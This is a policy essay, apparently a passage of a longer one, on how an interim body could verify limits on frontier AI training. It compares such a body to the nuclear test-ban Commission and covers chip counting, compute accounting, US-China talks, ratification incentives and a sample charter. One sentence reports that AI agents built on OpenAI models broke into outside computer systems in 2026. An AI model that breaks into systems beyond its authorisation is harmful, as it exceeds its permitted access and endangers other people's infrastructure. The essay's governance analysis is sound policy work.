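The idea has supporters in both the United States and China. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese authors, draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together. They argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on cross-border risks. In July 2026, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to back tools for pacing AI development.

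The existing public bodies have no treaty to prepare for and no right to inspect anyone. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI safety institutes, government teams that test models and study how to test them. China was not among the founders. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI research for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. The institutes could develop verification methods if governments asked them to, and Baker and colleagues list them as possible funders and partners for pilot projects.

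### What an early verification body could do

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. A government or company first declares what its large data centres have been doing. Inspectors must then confirm that the declared models came from the declared training, that the test results for those models are genuine, that the known data centres did nothing else with their chips, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre.

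An early body could begin with the simplest of these jobs at the data centre of a willing host. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and return later to check whether any chips had been removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately if they had physical access. A less intrusive method would verify each chip's approximate location from how quickly it answers signals from several distant servers. That method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place. An early body could pay experts to try to extract the key.

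Checking what the chips were doing is harder. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches: security features inside a chip could record its activity, a separate device could intercept the data that passes between chips, or sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use. Inspectors can use these records to repeat part of a declared job on a small computer cluster that both sides have secured, and see whether the results match.

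In what researchers call compute accounting, inspectors then add up the verified work and check whether the remaining chip time is enough for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips as fast as the H100s in the earlier example, and inspectors review 90 days of work. The total is 10,000 × 90 × 24, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip-hour allows 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 280,000 chip-hours. To rule one out, inspectors have to account for 98.7% of the chip-hours. If they account for only 95%, the remainder is enough for almost four such runs.

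If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the same centre could not exceed it alone in 90 days at that speed, because all its chips together would perform only about 7.8 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would mainly have to check that it wasn't running faster or working with other centres. How well a body can verify AI training therefore depends heavily on the limit, which governments have not chosen. An early body could at least tell them which limits its methods could support.

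It could also run mock inspections like the Commission's exercise in Namibia. One team would hide a training run inside a data centre's ordinary work, and another would look for it. This would not require a treaty, and neither side would have to expose a valuable model, because the hidden run could train a worthless one.

The table separates work that could start with volunteers from work that requires a right of access. It draws mainly on the reports by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

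| Task | With willing hosts | Only with legal access |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras | Enter any data centre and trace chips from the factory |
| Checking training runs | Try out sensors and repeat part of a declared job | Check centres whose owners refuse |
| Testing models | Agree on tests and run them on models that companies provide | Make a company submit the model it really uses |
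| Questioning staff | Write interview rules and plan how to protect whistleblowers | Question employees of an unwilling company |
| Finding hidden sites | Study satellite images and public records | Inspect a suspicious building |
| Reporting incidents | Agree on definitions and rehearse | Oblige companies to report |

Scher and Thiergart write that most of the verification methods they surveyed need years of research, but that inspectors who can enter a building and look at the machines can often manage without them. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be ready soonest, though no one knows how well these would work against a government whose staff are loyal or frightened. They expect cheats to get around the technical methods until those methods are much further developed. One of the faster technical options is a tamper-proof processor attached to existing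 chips, which Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test in under two years.

An early body without legal access would have the least mature verification methods and would lack the access that best compensates for their weaknesses. It could learn a great deal about whether verification can work, but it could tell governments almost nothing about what their rivals are doing.

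### What governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the talks. The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to later statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House statement uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

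A channel of this kind carries only what each government decides to report, so it can't verify anything by itself, but it could produce some of the groundwork for verification. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a shared threshold for telling each other about incidents, and probably technical staff to run the system. Of anything the two governments have discussed, that staff would come closest to a joint technical body.

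They would also have to define "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash. This matters because AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, and an affected government could easily have taken this for a deliberate attack.

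Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. But no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise would be difficult to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launch has no obvious way to tell whether a person or a program approved it.

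Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent had said before the meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be much closer to the work of a technical body, because inspectors could later use shared test methods. The two governments had confirmed a second round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

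In the United States, the main step is also voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. An auditor working under it might develop useful methods, but the company being audited can end the arrangement.

### First steps or replacements for law

Commentators who like these arrangements mostly describe them as a beginning. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, calls the incident channel a first step towards filling a gap. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes that China and the United States agree on what counts as a major risk, set deadlines for reporting and decide what happens when one of them fails to report. It also argues that without reports there will be no record of past cases from which to learn how the risks develop. The account quotes Jerry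 McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could act first while Washington moves slowly.

Others expect little to follow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations allow, but he thought dialogue could still serve as a confidence-building measure.

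Trump has come closest to treating informal understandings as an alternative to law. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation", yet he welcomes guardrails that he and Xi would agree between themselves. He has not said that these would make a treaty unnecessary, though it is hard to see where one would fit in. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this "can't wait until 2027". Her timetable leaves little room for a body that would spend years on research first, unless the ban and the research went ahead together.

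### Whether immature methods favour an early start

Supporters of the Commission argued that governments gain confidence in verification by watching it work. AI verification is in far more doubt, because its methods mostly exist on paper or in small trials, whereas seismologists had spent two decades on their system before negotiators discussed a test-ban text. A few years of work could therefore change governments' opinions a great deal.

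But a larger gap also takes longer to close. In the earlier example (V = 10, c = 4, p = 1, and both I and r at zero), the state ratified once its confidence in verification, q, rose above 0.4. If untested AI methods warrant a q of 0.1, a programme that triples it to 0.3 would be a scientific success, but the state still would not ratify. Similarly, the biological weapons experts' findings did not settle governments' doubts about verification.

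Tests may also lower confidence in verification. A red team might quickly defeat a promising method, and opponents of a treaty would cite the result for years. That is still better than finding the flaw after governments have relied on the method, but supporters should not assume that early work will help the case for a treaty.

Much of this research doesn't need an intergovernmental body, because universities, companies and philanthropists can pay for sensors and tamper-proof chips. The strongest reason to have a body is that rivals need to see the same tests. An American laboratory might convince American officials that a device is secure, but Chinese officials would want to take it apart themselves. Baker and colleagues say both sides would have to vet the devices that intercept data.

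### Whether an early body would put off negotiations

Critics of the Commission worry that governments with good interim services will not bother to ratify. For AI there is no signed text to ratify, so the ratification condition can't yet apply. Nobody can put a value on V, the treaty in force, until they know what the treaty would limit. The concern for AI is instead whether an early body would make governments slower to open negotiations.

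A minister who faces demands for a treaty can reply that experts are still studying the problem, and the experts will usually agree that they need more time. In the 1980s, some American officials valued work on CORRTEX because it used up time in this way. An AI verification body could also be used to delay a treaty, and there would be no treaty date by which to judge whether its work was late.

The reply is that a body cannot delay talks that nobody plans to hold. If Chan is right about the prospects for a treaty, the realistic alternative to early technical work is no work. An AI body would also give governments much less reassurance than the Commission does. Signatories of the test ban receive data on one another's conduct, and the nuclear powers have stopped testing. An AI body that relies on volunteers would neither give governments such data nor stop companies from training larger models,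 so a government that feared its rival's AI would have as much reason to want limits as before.

That makes full substitution less likely for AI than for nuclear testing, but the public and legislators could still mistake a technical body's work for protection. Voters who hear about a US–China AI body could conclude that someone is already checking AI systems, just as most respondents in the 2004 poll thought the United States already took part in the test-ban treaty.

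An early body would matter most if an event suddenly changed governments' minds. Baker and colleagues note that fear brought rivals together quickly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they suggest that an AI-enabled attack or a near miss might do the same. Governments in a hurry would use whatever tools were ready, which is the best argument for preparing them. But if a body had spent ten years learning to count training operations, a limit on training operations would be the easiest to agree on, even if the danger no longer came from training. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule can be easy to verify and still fail to address the risk.

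### Whether the methods would go out of date

AI verification can become less useful over time, whereas a seismometer that could detect an explosion in 1996 can detect one today. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at their upper limit on operations more capable, perhaps much more so, by the time a treaty takes effect. As an invented example, if the operations needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after five years what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. Even with perfect inspections, the limit would then do much less to restrict what models can do.

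New training methods could also directly undermine inspections. Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, which splits one run across several small data centres and so makes it harder to decide which sites to watch. They suggest, among other measures, limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. For instance, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have an outside link that is fast enough to answer users' questions and too slow for a shared training run. This limit would stop working if someone invented a training method that needed only a slow link.

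Some verification work would stay useful when governments changed the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that most rules would require inspectors to find out which models, data and code someone had used, so that they could run the agreed tests on them. A body that learned to do this securely could apply the skill to new rules. It could also draw on its experience with interviews, practice inspections and disputes over ambiguous findings.

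Scher and colleagues fear that waiting could make monitoring much harder, because chips may spread, the supply chain may become less concentrated, or AI may speed up its own development. Chips shipped now without secure features may also need to be retrofitted or replaced before inspectors can rely on them. Fast change is therefore a better argument against a fixed network built to last for decades than against early work. An AI body could not simply build its equivalent of the nuclear test-ban treaty's 337 monitoring facilities and keep them running.

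### Companies and their secrets

Companies own most advanced AI, whereas governments own the nuclear weapons they might test. A promise between the American and Chinese governments would not by itself give either one access to the other country's private data centres. Each government would first have to impose legal obligations on its own companies, as Triolo says of incident reports, and an American administration that prefers voluntary accords may not want to.

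Company ownership also gives inspectors an advantage that nuclear inspectors never had, because a company can let them in without asking a legislature to ratify anything. Some companies might gain from doing so. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly because it cannot control how buyers use them. Baker and colleagues argue that governments might allow sales they now forbid if sellers could prove that a customer was not using the chips for military work. Verification would then have paying users before any treaty existed, as seismology did because of earthquake research.

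Current policy gives this idea little support. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was placing few orders even for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it wants to develop its own chips. A scheme that rewards Chinese buyers with American chips offers a weaker incentive if they no longer want them.

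Companies that volunteer for inspection are also unrepresentative. The most willing are probably those with the least to hide, and they can send inspectors away when a new model becomes commercially valuable. Scher and Thiergart design their checks for well-resourced states that are trying to cheat, and a friendly trial at a company's data centre would reveal little about such states. The trial would still show how much inspections disrupt ordinary business, which companies would want to know before accepting a legal duty to allow them.

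Inspectors could also learn too much. Unlike a warhead, a trained model is a set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their treaty, and Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power among those who run it.

These proposals would use secure devices to compare a data centre's activity with its declaration and tell inspectors only whether the two matched. The information barriers designed for dismantling warheads work in a similar way. For AI, however, these methods are among those that need the most development. The checks available now depend mainly on people who enter buildings and talk to staff, and these are the most likely to expose sensitive information.

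The conflict between verification and secrecy is a good reason to start before a treaty. In a trial with a model of no value, a security failure would expose nothing valuable, and both sides could attack the equipment to see what leaked. Without such trials, the first serious test would come after a treaty takes effect and would involve a model worth stealing. Secrecy is therefore a weaker objection to an early technical body than to a rushed inspection system.

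### Where nuclear testing is a poor guide

A country can detect a rival's underground nuclear test with instruments on its own territory, because the explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. A training run produces no such signal, and from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Satellite images may show that the building exists, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods. An AI body therefore could not reproduce the Commission's most useful interim service, monitoring states that have accepted no inspections.

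This weakens both the hope that an early body would reassure governments about each other and the fear that it would satisfy them without a treaty. In the ratification condition, both arguments about the Commission depended on its stations, which raised q and I, the value of the interim service, together. An early AI body that tests methods in public but cannot observe rivals might raise q while I stays close to zero, which was the most favourable combination in the nuclear examples.

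The radioactive gases that reveal a nuclear test soon decay, whereas a data centre can keep sealed records that let inspectors repeat a sample of the work years later. But discovering a violation late may be much less useful for AI than for nuclear tests. A government that learns of one secret nuclear test can still respond before the rival has improved its arsenal much. By the time it learns of a secretly trained model, someone may have copied the model to other sites or put it to use.

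The diplomats who wrote the test ban also knew what they were banning. The nuclear powers had long experience of testing, understood what they gained from it and had largely stopped. Governments would have to limit superintelligence before anyone has built it and while companies compete to get closer to it, using a threshold that its own proposers describe as uncertain. Russia and the United States lost relatively little by giving up further nuclear tests in 1996. A country that gave up a lead in AI could lose much more, and better verification does not reduce that loss.

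The number of countries needed is the one large difference that favours AI. In the earlier example, each test-ban hold-out had a 75% chance of ratifying, but the chance that all of the other eight would ratify was about 10%. If an AI agreement needed only the United States and China, and the odds were the same, the chance that the other country would join would be 75% for each. In the example with perfect verification and no interim benefits, this raises the left side from 1 to 7.5, well above the political cost of 4.

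A pause by the United States and China alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, a third country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. The two could put their treaty into force without waiting for 44 states, but they would then have to persuade or pressure everyone else to accept it.

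## Rules that could keep an interim body from becoming permanent

The states that created the Commission set no date for it to close, gave all signatories access to its data and let any one of 44 governments keep the treaty from entering into force. Negotiators of other agreements have chosen differently on all three points. Their rules might help an interim body build confidence in verification without making ratification seem unnecessary, but each rule has a drawback.

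### Expiry dates

If an interim arrangement ends on a fixed day, governments that value it must ratify the treaty by then or lose it. The firmest example is in the law of the sea, where governments agreed in 1994 on new rules for mining the deep seabed and applied them provisionally from that November. The rules took full effect in July 1996, when several governments were still applying them without having ratified. According to the United Nations memorandum on provisional application, those governments could remain provisional members of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees the mining, until 16 November 1998 at the latest.

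A government that wanted to keep its seat therefore had more than two years to ratify, but the deadline gave no incentive to one that was content to leave.

Most expiry dates can be extended, and members who like an interim arrangement will usually extend it. The 1994 tropical timber agreement, for example, had a four-year term that its council could extend. The agreement never fully entered into force, but the council extended it several times, and it ran until a replacement took effect in December 2011.

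A deadline for one latecomer may work better. Brunei applied a Pacific trade agreement only provisionally while the other members had two years to approve Brunei's terms on services and government purchasing. Brunei then had two months to ratify. If either side missed its deadline, the agreement would cease to apply to Brunei unless the members decided otherwise. The agreement took full effect for Brunei in July 2009. Brunei presumably wanted to join anyway, so the deadline may only have sped up the process.

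An expiry date would have serious drawbacks for the Commission, because a worldwide network is hard to restart. A ten-year term would have ended in November 2006, six weeks after the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test. Governments would almost certainly have extended the term, which would have shown that the deadline was not serious. If they had let it lapse, a state that disliked monitoring could have ended it just by waiting.

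Under a science agreement between the European Community and Jordan, projects already under way would continue until they were finished if either side decided not to conclude the agreement. An expiry date could offer a similar compromise by ending signatories' seats and votes on the Commission while the stations kept recording.

### Benefits reserved for states that ratify

Critics of the Commission object that signatories get its services without ratifying. Reserving those services for states that ratify lowers I, the value of what a state already has, in the ratification condition p(qV − I) + r > c. The rows below use the earlier example, with V = 10, r = 0 and c = 4, so the state ratifies only if the left side is above 4.

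| Situation | q | I | p | Left side | Does the state ratify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every signatory receives the data | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Only ratifiers receive most of the data, and every station stays | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Only ratifiers receive most of the data, and hold-outs withdraw their stations | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Only ratifiers receive most of the data, every station stays, and eight other hold-outs must also ratify | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | No |

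The Commission depends on states that haven't ratified the treaty to run the network, so punishing them can damage the verification that makes the treaty worth joining. In the example, when I is 2, the state ratifies only if its confidence in verification is above 0.6.

The danger is real because the two largest hosts, the United States and Russia, are both hold-outs. Russia has 32 of the 337 planned facilities and the United States has more, so together they host at least 65, almost a fifth of the total. Carlson also lists China, Iran and Israel as hosts that had not ratified in 2019. A simple count may understate the harm, since a station near a test site is more useful than a distant one.

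India withdrew its planned stations during the 1996 dispute over entry into force. More than twenty years later, Carlson was still urging governments to persuade India to restore them.

A restriction on data would also put the most pressure on the wrong states. It would hurt governments with few instruments of their own, and most of those governments host few stations. The United States and Russia, however, could fall back on their national systems.

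Votes may be easier than data to withhold from states that have not ratified, because monitoring stations don't depend on votes. At the 2003 conference on entry into force, only states that had ratified were entitled to make decisions. South Africa, which had ratified, wanted the final declaration to mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, which had not ratified, objected, and the conference left the treaty out. Johnson (2003), in *Beyond Article XIV*, considers this a missed opportunity to tell Israel that only ratification would give it the right to block a text.

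Given its concerns about regional security, Israel seems unlikely to have ratified for the sake of a paragraph in a declaration. A vote on something more valuable, such as the Commission's budget or its choice of executive secretary, might be a stronger incentive. But signatories also fund the Commission, and a government without a vote might stop paying.

### Thresholds that no single state can block

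Reserving benefits achieves little when one more ratification has as little as a 10% chance of bringing the treaty into force. The direct remedy is to make the rule for entry into force easier to meet. The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it, which put pressure on latecomers but risked leaving out the states that mattered most.

The 1994 seabed agreement needed 40 states to enter into force, including at least seven from a listed group, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. This rule guaranteed that some important states would take part without giving any one of them a veto.

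A similar rule for the test ban might have required 60 ratifications, including those of three of the five recognised nuclear powers. Britain and France ratified in 1998 and Russia in 2000. By September 2003, 105 states had ratified, so the treaty would have been in force by then. To leave in 2023, Russia would have had to withdraw formally and give its reasons, not just revoke its ratification.

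But Russia insisted during the talks on a strict rule for entry into force, and it might not have ratified in 2000 if doing so would have bound it before the United States and China. With a lower threshold, each ratification does more to bring the treaty into force. That gives governments that want the treaty a reason to join, but it also gives any government that fears being bound alone a reason to hesitate.

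Governments have sometimes lowered a ratification threshold after adopting a treaty. Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted in 2004 to change how the convention is supervised, needed ratification by every party to the convention. In May 2009, while that protocol was still not in force, governments adopted a stopgap, Protocol 14 bis, that needed only three ratifications. Protocol 14 entered into force on 1 June 2010, and the stopgap ended the same day. The stopgap did not prevent the last ratification, but it is unclear from the dates whether it helped. A government also risks much less by accepting new supervisory procedures than by giving up nuclear tests.

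### Four ways around the 44-state rule

Carlson examines four ways to bring the whole test-ban treaty into effect without waiting for every hold-out. One is a new treaty with the same text but an easier entry-into-force rule. In a shorter version, the parties would declare that the existing treaty applies among them. That would avoid reopening the text, but some states might have to ratify again, and the legal effect would be uncertain unless all current ratifiers took part.

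The treaty is legally difficult to amend before it enters into force, because its amendment procedure applies only from then. A partial precedent is the 1994 seabed agreement, which substantially changed part of the Law of the Sea Convention before the convention took effect.

Carlson suggests that ratifying states could also waive the rule, although the treaty has no waiver clause, by adopting a protocol or resolution declaring that they no longer insist on ratification by all 44 states. They could delay its effect until particular countries had joined, for example waiting for the United States but not for North Korea. He thinks the regular conferences on entry into force could take this decision. Johnson says the negotiating record makes clear that they cannot. Carlson replies that if every ratifying state behaves as though the treaty is in force, "the law will follow the facts".

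The fourth route is for states to apply the whole treaty provisionally. Carlson thinks this would need the agreement of the states that adopted the text, perhaps through another UN General Assembly resolution.

He considers all four routes unrealistic because each would need consensus among the ratifying states, which he thinks is unlikely. Without consensus, the treaty could split into two systems, with some ratifiers bound and others not. He also finds it hard to imagine starting without the United States, which is central to the treaty's aims and pays a large share of the costs.

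Early entry into force would not end the interim arrangements either. In 2019, nine states that hosted stations or were due to host them had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Those stations would have to continue under provisional rules until their hosts ratified.

The routes Carlson described have become less attractive since Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. Russia can no longer object as a ratifying state, but a waiver would now bind only two of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, Britain and France.

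### Provisional application among willing states

Johnson has argued for the fourth route since 2003, when she drafted a short protocol for it. Every state that had ratified the treaty would apply it provisionally unless it opted out. A state that had signed but not ratified could opt in by notifying the UN Secretary-General, without waiting for its legislature. Everything in the treaty except the entry-into-force rule would apply provisionally until the treaty entered into force. The ratifying states could adopt the protocol at a two- or three-day conference, under their own voting rules, so that one objector could not block it.

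In a 2006 issue of UNIDIR's journal, she added that a treaty in provisional force would give the UN a stronger legal basis for acting against a state that tested. It might not stop the first test, but it could discourage other countries from following. She also expected some slow governments to ratify for fear of missing out.

The most serious objection is that provisional application would delay entry into force indefinitely. Johnson replies that history suggests the opposite and gives two examples. States began to apply the treaty on conventional forces in Europe provisionally in July 1992, and it entered into force that November. The seabed rules went from provisional application to entry into force in less than two years.

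Neither example closely resembles the test ban. The European treaty was delayed while governments sorted out the consequences of the Warsaw Pact's collapse, and the states involved still wanted it. In the seabed case, Johnson says provisional application convinced mining companies that they could not overturn the limits on them. But the 1994 agreement also rewrote the disputed rules, as Carlson notes, so governments may have joined because they had won concessions.

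Other cases had mixed results. Of the 29 parties that declared they would provisionally apply the 1993 cocoa agreement, 18 later ratified it, according to the United Nations memorandum. The timber agreement never fully entered into force, and the GATT stayed provisional for 47 years.

Another objection is that Washington might respond by withholding its fifth of the Commission's budget, and the other members would have to pay 25% more to make up the difference. In 2018, when the budget was $132 million, a fifth was about $26 million. Johnson points out that this is small next to most countries' defence budgets, and that the United States would lose posts in Vienna and access to the network's data. She wrote before the present American administration began to question the network's value, so her point about what the United States would lose is probably weaker now.

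Some also objected that provisional application would let India, Pakistan and North Korea escape pressure to join. Johnson answered that, with the United States opposed to the treaty, "they are off the hook now". That is a fair reply, but it shows only that provisional application would do little harm, not that it would get the three states to join.

Her opt-in clause would let a president accept the treaty's duties without the legislature, which is what Republican senators complained about in 2016. It would also give a signatory inspections and a binding ban without ratification. That would make I almost as large as V in the ratification condition, so the signatory would gain little more by ratifying. Supporters might not mind, because a state that had opted in would already be bound, but a later president could find it easier to leave than if the state had ratified.

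Johnson made her proposal partly because she thought the moratorium was close to collapse. She reported in 2003 that many in Washington expected President Bush to approve new nuclear tests if he won re-election. He won, but the United States did not test. The moratorium lasted without provisional application, which weakens the case that it was urgent then but is little guide to the threats since 2025.

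Ten years later, Johnson's *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* called provisional application a possible "fall-back" and said it would increase the incentives to bring in the remaining states. Johnson also warned against doing whatever it took to get the last ratifications. Some of the Indian officials and scholars she had spoken to feared that Pakistan might hold out for political or economic benefits even after India was ready to join. A rule that requires every listed state to ratify gives the last one great bargaining power. Provisional application would reduce that power because the other states would already have a working treaty.

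Carlson prefers a narrower version, in which willing states would apply only Article I, the ban itself. This would avoid disputes over inspections and funding, and he thinks it could put more political pressure on the hold-outs. But he warns that critics would exploit a poor turnout. Turnout could easily be poor, since no state used the provisional application allowed by a 1995 agreement on fish stocks. The states most likely to volunteer are also those that never intended to test.

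### Scheduled political reviews

The test-ban treaty already provides for regular reviews, at which the states that have ratified it decide by consensus how to speed up ratification. They first met in 1999 and then every two years. Carlson counted ten conferences by March 2019.

The 2003 conference agreed on twelve practical measures, including regional seminars, legal help with ratification, and demonstrations of the network's civil uses. A special representative and a fund to promote ratification had wide support, but the conference listed them only as ideas to consider. According to UNIDIR's journal, Johnson concluded that the 2005 meeting had virtually no political or public impact. The United States boycotted that meeting and the previous two.

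Since the 2003 conference, total ratifications have risen from 105 to 179, but those from the 44 required states have risen only from 32 to 35. The legal help and seminars may well have assisted some of the other 71 countries, most of which had little reason to refuse. The conferences also gave Colombia a place to raise its problem with unpaid dues, which it later overcame. But there is no sign that the conferences have changed a hold-out's mind about security.

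Their weakness is that failure has no consequences. The delegates adopt a declaration, the Commission carries on and everyone meets again two years later. The need for consensus makes this worse, because the least ambitious government can weaken any decision.

A review has more force if something lapses unless governments act. In May 1996, parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe provisionally applied changes to it until 15 December. If the changes had not entered into force by then, the parties had to review them. A similar rule for the Commission could suspend some less essential services, such as training, until ministers had met and voted on a waiver. The suspension would mostly hurt small countries that have already ratified, unless the rule exempted them.

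### A sample charter for an AI verification body

An AI verification body could include such rules from the start, because no signatory yet has benefits to defend. The clauses below illustrate this for a body that would test ways to verify limits on AI training at data centres whose owners agreed to take part. The periods and numbers are invented.

| Clause | Draft rule | Risk it reduces | Risk it adds |
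|---|---|---|---|
| Term | The body closes after six years. Members may extend it once, by three years, if treaty talks have begun. Trials under way may finish. | The interim becomes permanent. | Skilled staff leave as the end approaches, or governments open sham talks to gain time. |
| Membership | Any state may join if it opens one large data centre to trials. Work starts when China and the United States have joined. | States take the benefits and contribute nothing. | Either of the two can prevent the start. |
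| Data access | Everyone can read the methods and test results. Findings about a particular data centre go only to its host until a treaty is in force, then to the treaty's parties. | Interim reports make a treaty seem unnecessary. | Governments see little immediate reward for taking part. |
| Trigger for negotiation | Ministers meet within six months of three successful mock inspections in a row, and by the end of year four at the latest. They vote in public on whether to open talks, by simple majority. | Research goes on for ever without a political decision. | Talks begin before the methods work, or an outvoted government leaves. |

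The data rule would avoid much of the Commission's hosting dilemma. Members would never receive regular reports on their rivals, so the body would not have to threaten to withdraw them. It could still raise confidence by letting American and Chinese experts attack the same equipment and see the results. Access to export-controlled chips could provide the missing reward, though American policy currently opposes this.

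However, the body would depend far more on each host than the Commission does. The Commission could lose a few stations and still detect a large explosion. If China or the United States closed its data centre to trials, the body would lose half of the partnership it was created to test. Requiring both countries to host reduces the temptation to observe without taking part, but it also gives each a veto over the work.

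Governments could manipulate the trigger more easily than any other clause. A government opposed to limits on AI could insist on harder and harder mock inspections, so that inspectors never succeeded three times in a row. The fixed date in year four guards against this. But if the methods were still poor by then, ministers would face the same problem as the negotiators on biological weapons, who began talks while governments still doubted that anyone could detect cheating.
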